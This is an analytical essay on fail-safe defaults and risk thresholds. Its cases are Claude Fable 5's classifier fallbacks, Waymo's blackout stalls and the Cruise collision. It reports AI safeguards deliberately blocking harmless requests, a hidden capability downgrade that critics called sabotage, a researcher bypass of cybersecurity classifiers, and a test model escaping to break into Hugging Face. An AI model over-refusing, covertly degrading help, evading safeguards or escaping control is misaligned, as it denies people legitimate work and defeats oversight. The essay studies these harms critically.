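A more permissive design adds up the warning signs and refuses only when the total is high enough. In one software vendor's published example, checks for three warning signs have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refuses at 0.6, so any one check can fail completely without stopping the action. Zabolotnii compared this design with a rule that every check must pass, using constructed coding tasks that included 63 proposed changes the system should have blocked. The vendor's settings let 56 of them through, while the stricter rule let none through. The two rules became identical once the refusal threshold was no higher than the smallest weight, because any single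 failure was then enough to refuse.

The stricter rule did much worse on new cases written by another company's model, which had not seen the checks. It admitted 35 of the 79 cases it should have stopped. Some of those 35 were test errors or lay outside what the checks were meant to detect, but the rule still missed 16 of the 62 cases that the checks should have covered. As at Clapham, defaulting to stop did not help when nothing detected the failure.

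Zabolotnii also lists harms that blocking can cause: delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers. The study did not measure these harms in real use. Its checks wrongly blocked only two of 87 harmless constructed cases, but a longer list of checks could block many more. If each check wrongly fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, six checks block about 11% of harmless actions and twenty block about 33%. Treating "unknown" as a failure blocks even more whenever a data source goes down.

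### Reasons to resolve doubt upward

These designs respond to doubt in quite different ways, partly because "more restrictive" means something different in each.

| Design | Who classifies | Where doubt leads |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed use | Provider | High-risk duties, unless the provider claims an exemption |
| AI Act, unlisted use | Legislators, through the list | No high-risk duties under Annex III |
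| Capability thresholds | Developer | Stronger safeguards, with the model still released |
| Tan's procedure | Engineering organisation | A person decides, or the work continues without AI |
| Runtime contract | Automatic checks | The agent tries another way, asks a person, waits or stops |

Missing evidence is a good reason to put a system in the higher class. A firm that could keep its system in the lower class until somebody proved it dangerous would have little reason to test it. If doubt leads to the higher class, the firm has to produce evidence to move the system to the lower one, and it is usually better placed than anyone else to produce that evidence.

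Under the AI Act, providers also have a financial incentive to underestimate how much oversight a system needs, because they classify their own systems and save money if the risk class is lower. Even an honest provider may read a vague exemption in its own favour, so mistakes will probably lean towards too little oversight. Penalties help only if the authority finds these mistakes.

Putting a system in too high a class may also be easier to correct than putting it in too low a class. A developer can remove a safeguard it turns out not to need, but cannot recall stolen model weights. This argument is weaker if the higher class stops people from using the system at all, as with the long drug trials that Sunstein describes. A company that has cancelled a product may not restart it when the rules change.

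### What over-classification costs

The more systems an authority classifies as high-risk, the less time it has to inspect each one. Suppose it has 2,000 inspection hours a year and 20 systems that need scrutiny, so it can spend 100 hours on each. If it cautiously classifies another 180 systems as high-risk and divides its time evenly, each gets ten hours, including the 20 that most need scrutiny. The authority can avoid some of this by ranking systems within the high-risk class, but it then has to classify them all again.

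Caution also delays benefits. In the weld example, if 99% of welds are sound and the rest have cracks, sending only flagged welds to an inspector saves about £282,000 per 1,000 welds compared with inspecting every image, even after subtracting the expected cost of the extra failures. At that share of sound welds, the arrangement passes the ALARP test even with a disproportion factor of 10. A firm that still inspects every image because it once classified the network as dangerous loses that saving, though the law doesn't require the extra inspections.

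The more burdensome a class is, the more a company gains by describing its system so that it falls outside that class. It may call a recommendation "supplementary information" or state a narrower purpose for a product than customers actually use it for. The European Commission's draft covers both tactics, but authorities can apply it only to systems they examine. Tan's procedure has a similar loophole, because an engineer could retype an AI draft and call the original "advice". The firm must at least record what the AI contributed, so an auditor could compare that record with the engineer's version.

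Some restrictions outlast the reasons for them. The person who knew why a system was put in the higher class leaves, and nobody else wants to take responsibility for lowering its classification. Defaulting to the higher class when in doubt makes such restrictions more common, because they are then based on doubt rather than on a finding that somebody could later disprove.

### Making an upward default correctable

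An expiry date is meant to make someone review the restriction, but the rule has to specify what happens if nobody does. If the restriction ends automatically, a missed deadline can release a dangerous system, but if it continues indefinitely, the date has no effect. A workable compromise is to extend the restriction for a short, fixed period and pass the decision to someone more senior, who must either end the restriction or renew it with written reasons.

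None of the designs here quite makes restrictions lapse by default. Under a runtime contract, approvals lapse when the facts change, but restrictions have no comparable limit. The European Commission must review the uses in Annex III every year, but an entry stays until the Commission acts. It can remove an entry only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not reduce overall protection.

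Whoever classifies a system upward should also record what evidence would lower the class. Tan's target does part of this by identifying the check that somebody would have to build. For the weld network, a firm might stop inspecting every image once the network had caught 299 cracked welds in a row, which would show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 1% of such cracks. If 5% of welds are cracked, this takes about 6,000 welds. If one in 1,000 is cracked, it takes about 299,000, and the firm would do better to test the network on a collection of known cracks, provided they resemble those that occur in use. Retraining the network would restart the count. A developer that replaces its models every few months may never finish a long test, so it needs a condition it can meet before the next release.

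An appeal lets people outside the original decision challenge it. Providers have reason to contest a class that is too high, so an appeal open only to them would correct only that mistake. A rejected job applicant should be able to ask for a higher class, and a hospital waiting for a diagnostic tool should be able to ask for a lower one. Public registration lets outsiders see which systems providers have exempted, so the applicant could at least find out that an exemption exists.

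## Graceful degradation: reduced service in place of refusal

A restriction does less damage if it leaves people with something that works. *Graceful degradation* means losing functions in planned steps while keeping the most important ones, instead of stopping altogether. Hospital engineers plan for it when they wire the emergency generator to the operating theatres and ventilators but not to the laundry.

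Closing a hospital when its mains power failed would be a shutdown. Switching the whole load to a second mains supply would be redundancy, because the hospital would lose no service. If a ventilator's backup battery ran down while its display showed a full charge, that would be a silent failure, because the loss would be unplanned and nobody would know about it. In AI systems, planned degradation can be hard to distinguish from silent failure, because a weaker model's answer can look just like a stronger one's.

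### A guard and a second system

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which an AI system does the work while a monitor checks for violations of critical properties. As long as the monitor detects none, a switch passes on the AI's output. If the AI fails, a trusted system takes over, and the monitor returns control to the AI once it has recovered.

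The monitor, or *guard*, can be much simpler than the system it watches. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain this with *viability domains*, regions of operation in which a system stays safe. Engineers can judge the state of a reactor core from a few flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear readings, without a detailed model of what happens inside. In their earlier report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a series of systems in nuclear plants that control the reactor, limit it when it leaves normal operation, and finally shut it down. The middle step is useful because simple guards raise false alarms and intervene crudely, and a false alarm that reduces a reactor's output disrupts the plant much less than one that stops the reactor.

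A guard is useful only if it fails less often than the AI, and on different occasions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires more assurance for the guard than for the AI, and warns of common-cause failure if both rely on similar input data. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and its guard misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 100,000 cases. But if a dirty camera lens causes a tenth of the AI's errors and makes the guard miss all of those, about eleven times as many get through.

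Designers also need rules for switching between systems. The second system may have to take control quickly and smoothly in the middle of a task. If it takes over and hands back control at the same reading, small fluctuations can cause repeated switching, so the condition for returning to full service should be stricter than the condition for reducing it.

A good second system also changes how readily the gate should act. Let u be the share of a harmless request's value that the second system still delivers, and v the share of a dangerous request's harm that it still allows. Restricting a harmless case then costs only (1 − u)B, and restricting a dangerous one prevents (1 − v)L. The gate should restrict when

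p > (1 − u)B / [(1 − u)B + (1 − v)L].

With L = 99B, u = 80% and v = 10%, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.22%. A designer who replaces refusal with a decent fallback can therefore justify stopping many more harmless requests. But if the fallback can't do a user's work at all, u is zero and the threshold for that user is about 1.1%, so a gate set at 0.22% is far too strict.

### Claude Fable 5

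Anthropic released a system of this kind with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, flagged requests to Fable 5 that were about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looked like *distillation*, which is training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice.

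The classifiers are the guard here and Opus 4.8 is the second system, but neither is quite what a reactor engineer would expect. The classifiers use machine learning, and Anthropic acknowledges that they miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) accepts that checking a language model will probably involve more AI, but calls for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

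The backup system in a reactor or an aircraft is usually less capable but more trustworthy than the primary one. As a fallback, Opus 4.8 is safer only in that it can give an attacker less help. Nobody has shown that its answers are more often right, and switching to it could make a wrong answer more likely for someone with a harmless medical question.

Anthropic later chose the fallback model according to the type of risk. Claude Opus 5, released in the summer, took over the flagged biology requests, while Opus 4.8 kept the cybersecurity ones. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 has its own two-stage cybersecurity guard. A probe checks the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model evaluates the requests the probe flags. This should reduce false alarms but, as in the hybrid arrangement for welds, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second.

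### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic tuned the Fable 5 classifiers to block requests that it knew were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls a "safety margin". On a scale from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous requests, the classifier has to block the dangerous end and the ambiguous middle. Anthropic moved the boundary further, into the harmless part, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

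The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, in line with the low threshold that follows when L is very large. It also protects against people who try to get past the safeguards, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were harmless anyway. A calculation that treats each request separately leaves out this benefit, so a margin can be worth having even where the requests inside it pose almost no danger.

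In July Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow. They should block ransomware and other clearly criminal work, along with what Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's system with permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of those requests but still blocked "a large fraction" of them as part of the margin. The classifiers should allow debugging, log analysis and incident response, and Anthropic considers blocking them a probable error.

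Anthropic was stricter with biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it had not yet built a classifier that could tell a student's question from a weapon-maker's.

### Three months of corrections

Users immediately complained about fallbacks on harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

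The first big change was a full shutdown instead of reduced service. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the beginning of July. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

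On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms, and clinicians could get more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

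A drop of 85% can come from a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or from one that lets more of both through. Anthropic attributes the drop to the first, but it gave no matching figure for harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier still generally triggers on them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came without reducing safety.

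Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards. The safeguards became more accurate, but some of the reduction comes from a less restrictive policy, under which Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws but not write code that exploits them.

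### What an average hides

At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This sounds like a small cost, and for most users it was. But suppose that 4% of sessions belong to people whose work always triggers a classifier, and that the other 96% of sessions trigger one 1% of the time. The average is then

4% + 0.96 × 1% = 4.96%.

A company could truthfully report "under 5%" while one group of users never got the model they were paying for.

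Independent testers found this kind of concentration. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, and that most of those fallbacks came on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. (Artificial Analysis counted tasks and Anthropic counted sessions, so the 8% does not contradict the 5%.)

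Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 ranked second on the science test with the fallback switched on and 94th without it. Without the fallback, its science score dropped by almost 38 points, while its overall score hardly moved. These results are good evidence for graceful degradation, but exam questions are an easy case because an older model can often answer them. A chemist who needs something that only the newest model can do gets much less from the fallback.

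Long tasks are more likely than short ones to trigger a classifier. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, a session of 50 requests does so about 5% of the time, and a session of 700 does so about half the time. Anthropic advertised Fable 5's lead as largest on long, complex work. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks, sometimes with a switch to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

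### Downgrades that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman reports that the model would still answer and that the intervention was "not visible to the user". Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, a 319-page safety document that accompanied the launch, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

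AI researchers and policy experts described this as sabotage, and Anthropic reversed it within about a day. Flagged requests would now openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programs calling the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told the reporter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's argument for secrecy. The company wrote that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anyone who can see when a safeguard triggers can learn where its boundary lies, so a visible safeguard needs a wider margin, which stops more harmless requests. Anthropic therefore warned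 users to expect more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

This is a real drawback of openness, but the hidden version had one too. People usually notice a wrongful restriction and complain, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred restrictive defaults, but they won't complain about a downgrade they can't see. Anthropic's own checks would therefore have been the only evidence for the claim of "very few false positives".

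Hidden downgrades are particularly dangerous in safety work. A researcher who unknowingly gets deliberately weakened help with a program that monitors AI training may build a monitor that misses things or abandon a method that works. A firm that had measured one weld network's error rates could no longer trust its estimate of how many cracks get through if it unknowingly received another network's readings on some images. Switching to a weaker model changes the answers, unlike the switches between equivalent servers that operators of large websites often, and rightly, hide.

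A notice on the screen does not fully solve this. When Fable 5 ran inside Claude Code, the software recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. An automated pipeline that reads only the answers would not detect the switch. Each answer should come with the name of the model that produced it, in a form that a program can read.

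Being open about a restriction also does not remove it. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company cited national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones. The second reason means that the harm in the threshold formula includes harm to Anthropic's business, which a regulator would have no reason to count.

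### Early and restricted, or later and open

Anthropic defends its broad safeguards mainly by arguing that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the model's release by "weeks or months". Compared with a delay, the restrictions seem to hurt almost nobody, because biologists would have had to use an older model either way and everyone else got the new one sooner.

That defence is convincing for June, but it no longer applied two months later, when the company had its refined classifier. Professional biology was still off limits then because Anthropic considers the research itself too easy to misuse. From then on, the restriction is justified only if the misuse it prevents outweighs the research it holds back.

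Security professionals object that the restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused, and staff lost time switching to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Attackers can use such models from the start. Bianco writes for Cisco's security division, which sells products to worried defenders, but the asymmetry is plausible. A fallback that could read the evidence would have helped Hugging Face more than a refusal did. Bianco advises organisations to track how often their model refuses and to keep a second one ready.

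The strength of this objection depends on what the restricted model adds to the tools attackers already have. If attackers can do the same thing elsewhere, blocking it prevents little harm, and L should be small. Anthropic has some evidence that its models add a lot in biology. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, which is useful for gene therapy and potentially for making dangerous viruses.

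The evidence favours the critics in routine cybersecurity. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company presented this as proof that the bypass was minor. But it also means that blocking the work had protected almost nobody, and Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocked more of it. The change may still be defensible as a buffer against more serious bypasses, but it makes defenders' daily work harder. The September decision to let Fable 5.1 search for flaws suggests that Anthropic came to see the earlier limit as too strict.

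### Verified access

The same request can be routine from a hospital's security team and alarming from a stranger. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier can't determine from the request alone. Verified-access programmes check the person or organisation beforehand, then relax the safeguards for them.

In the threshold formula, verification lowers p. Suppose 2% of the strangers who ask for a certain kind of help mean harm. If L = 99B, the gate should restrict them all. If vetting makes malicious users a hundred times rarer, p falls to about 0.02% and the gate should allow the request. But vetting does not reduce L, so a stolen account or a dishonest employee can still do as much damage as before. A programme therefore needs to monitor users after admitting them as well as vet them beforehand.

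These programmes started small. In its September announcement, Anthropic described one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme covered weaker models, with access to Mythos-class models to follow. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point. Anthropic told scientists who received discounted subscriptions or free credits that they too were still limited to Opus-class models for biology and chemistry.

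OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before admitting it. The company concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Selecting users this way favours large, established institutions, which can produce the paperwork. A small laboratory abroad may be just as trustworthy but have no way to show it. Verification also takes time that people don't have in an emergency. A hospital that first applies on the morning of a ransomware attack will spend that day with the weaker model. Its security team needs to apply, and test what it can do with each model, before anything goes wrong.

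## When stopping is itself dangerous

Premise 3 of the argument for restriction is that the restricted state is safe. Welding is an easy case because an empty vessel waiting in a yard is already safe. A car stopped in the middle of a junction may not be, and even shutting down a reactor unnecessarily carries some risk.

### Turning safety problems into reliability problems

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that using AI in a dangerous system is often a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Suppose an AI controls a chemical process, and a separate, already approved safety function built from conventional technology shuts the process down if the pressure gets too high. If the AI makes a bad decision, the safety function stops the process and the company loses some production, but nobody gets hurt. Engineers then have to show that the AI doesn't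 cause too many shutdowns, which is much easier than proving a neural network safe. They can even let the AI keep learning while it runs, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works.

Winther and Fredriksen propose adding a monitor and keeping the plant's old control program as the fallback, so that automatic shutdowns are rare. The safety case then needs little more than evidence that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

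Some systems have no separate safety function because the control program keeps them safe. Engineers who add AI to one of these have to show that the monitor will switch back to the original program before the system becomes unsafe, that the original program can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that program fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable in many cases, depending on how fast the system changes. A tank that takes ten minutes to overflow leaves plenty of time to switch, but a car at 30 miles an hour leaves much less because it travels 13 metres in a second.

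This is a good argument, and probably correct for many industrial plants, but it only works if the system has a safe state to enter. Winther and Fredriksen cite railway signals that turn to "stop", and a train held at one is protected by the signals behind it. They also list self-driving cars among the things a safety function might protect, although they accept that AI may be the only realistic way to drive one. A car's nearest equivalent to a shutdown is the *minimal risk condition*, which the industry standard SAE J3016 defines, roughly, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. That definition doesn't account for other harms, such as the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the car.

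### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo runs driverless taxis there that treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, taking turns with other traffic. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, explains that the company set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

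The check is a conservative failure default. When the car is unsure, it stays where it is and a person decides. The person usually answers promptly, and waiting a few extra seconds at a junction does hardly any harm.

In a January filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 p.m. requests to the remote workers rose far above normal, the workers fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

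During those eleven hours the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, roughly three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

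That record is respectable for each crossing taken separately, but it doesn't show how much the stopped cars got in the way. Even at the two-minute minimum, 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours of stationary vehicles. The harm depended on where each car stood and for how long. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March how long the vehicles had obstructed traffic, or how many remote workers the company had for each car. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. (SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to confuse stops with vehicles.)

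### What the stopped cars blocked

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of its emergency services as well, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight. The Saturday before, there had been six. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one such vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Fire department records show three cases of interference with emergency work:

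- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other units could get through.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to a working fire and told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked the street to one of the fire units, and 21 minutes after that first message a dispatcher was on hold with the company.

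Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," a Waymo representative told the hearing, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Neither Waymo's count nor the city's is complete. Waymo had spoken of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, and its filing mentioned two cars that responders had moved. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders moved Waymo cars. The city says it can't easily separate the cars' effects from the blackout's. But its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to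 record blocked roads, so its figures are probably too low.

The blackout also increased the need for clear roads. Emergency calls rose by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%, partly because people were stuck in lifts. Needless stops therefore did more harm than usual when they were most common.

The threshold formula can account for this. If a needless stop does harm H to people and a crash does harm L, the car should wait only if the chance of a crash is above H/(H + L), leaving aside the passengers' lost time. Suppose that on a normal day a needless wait does 1/100,000 as much harm as a crash. The car should then wait if the chance of a crash is above about one in 100,000. If a blackout makes the wait ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about one in 10,000. If the estimated chance of a crash from crossing is one in 30,000 on both days, the car should wait on the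 normal day but cross during the blackout, whereas a fixed rule about when to ask for help would have it do the same thing on both.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive, while Waymo called the event a "novel challenge". The evidence supports Koopman's view. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, but it could learn little from those about an outage in which hundreds of cars might need help at once.

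In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Smith adds that if the outage had taken down all wireless communication, the cars couldn't have received any remote help.

Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum requirement for a minimal risk condition. He says a car has arguably not reached that condition if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. The car may then belong in level 3 of the standard, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must handle its own failures.

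### The fix and the new rules

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars have more context about the dark signals there and ask for confirmation less often. It also now gets an alert when these requests suddenly increase. The blackout marker is probably the more valuable change, because better information can reduce needless stops without making the cars accept more risk, while the alert only helps staff react sooner.

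Neither change would obviously help with other kinds of disruption. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to see the city's fireworks, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which the mayor told the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". Some residents want robotaxis off the streets during large events. Smith told ABC7 that this might work in the short term but not permanently, because a hospital technician may need a ride to work that night. Restricting the whole fleet can therefore also hurt people.

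California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the requirements the department adopted in April. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report immobilised vehicles. The department may also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

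In September the governor signed Senate Bill 1246, which sets emergency response requirements for robotaxi companies (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*). Penalties begin when a vehicle has blocked first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). They can reach $10,000, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028 (International Business Times UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). Thirty minutes is a long time in an emergency, and only one of the fire department's three cases, the ambulance's delay, is known to have lasted that long.

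San Francisco also asked the utilities commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. The commission's proposed decision of September covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicles without driver controls, but not emergency plans (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*). A month earlier, the commission had let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo's fleet may therefore grow before the commission requires such plans.

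Regulators can't solve the problem just by demanding less cautious cars. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that in November 2026 the motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. These wrongful permissions happened in a different setting, and nothing suggests that the changes after the blackout caused them, but they show that one company's cars can be too cautious at a dark junction and not cautious enough on a freeway.

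### The Cruise collision

The cars at the dark signals waited too long, but in another San Francisco incident, on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi moved when it should have stayed still. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

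According to Cruise's recall notice to the federal road safety regulator, the car dragged the woman because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and so tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it stationary. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. The car stopped sooner because one rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and a diagnostic check attributed the difference to a failed sensor.

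The car followed its default for what to do after a collision and pulled over. That would have been reasonable after the kind of crash the software had registered, but the actual crash was different. Designers also had good reason to keep stopped cars out of traffic. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that in the months before August 2023, city officials documented dozens of cases in which autonomous vehicles had stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic.

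*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises the car for failing to build an accurate picture of the scene after the impact and for responding too aggressively. It also argues that a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy for complex situations like this one. The car chose its safe state using the same system that had just lost track of a person. A car that has hit something it can't identify could instead stay still until someone has checked, even if it blocks a lane. If dragging a person is a million times as bad as blocking that lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in a million.

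California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

### Conditions for a safe state

Neither "stay where you are" nor "pull over" is always safe. A restricted state supports premise 3 only if it meets four conditions:

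1. **It is safe for other people.** The passengers in a stopped Waymo car were in little danger from the wait, but a patient waiting for the ambulance behind it may have been.
2. **It stays safe for as long as it has to last.** A pause of ten seconds at a junction and one of 40 minutes are different states. The designer should set a maximum duration and decide what happens when it runs out.
3. **It is safe in the situation that actually exists.** Something has to identify that situation, preferably something other than the component that may have failed.
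4. **It is safe when many units enter it at once.** A test with one car can't establish this.

The last condition is easy to overlook because the harm from a single unit can be negligible. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman told Mexico Business News. Suppose each long stop has a 1% chance of blocking a route that an emergency crew needs. If 60 cars stop independently, the chance that at least one blocks a crew is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

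A vessel held in a construction yard meets all four conditions, although enough held vessels could eventually block access to the fire hydrants. An aircraft in flight has no stopped state that meets any of them. If no acceptable state exists, the designer has to build a fail-operational system, which keeps working despite the fault, or keep the AI away from decisions that could leave the system unable to continue or stop safely.

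### More sensors instead of more caution

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while more evidence can reduce both. Engineers often get this evidence by combining several sensors and choosing how many must detect a danger before the system stops.

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases, independently of the others. If either of two sensors can stop the system, it misses a danger only when both miss it:

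0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

But it gives a false alarm whenever at least one of them does:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

If both sensors must trip, the two figures change places. With three sensors of which two must trip, the system misses a danger when exactly two miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

The same calculation gives about 0.03% for false alarms.

The table also gives the total harm from errors in a million cases if one case in 1,000 is dangerous, with each false alarm counted as 1 and each missed danger as 99.

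| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 10,980 |
| Either of two trips | 0.01% | 1.99% | 19,890 |
| Both of two must trip | 1.99% | 0.01% | 2,070 |
| Two of three must trip | 0.03% | 0.03% | 327 |

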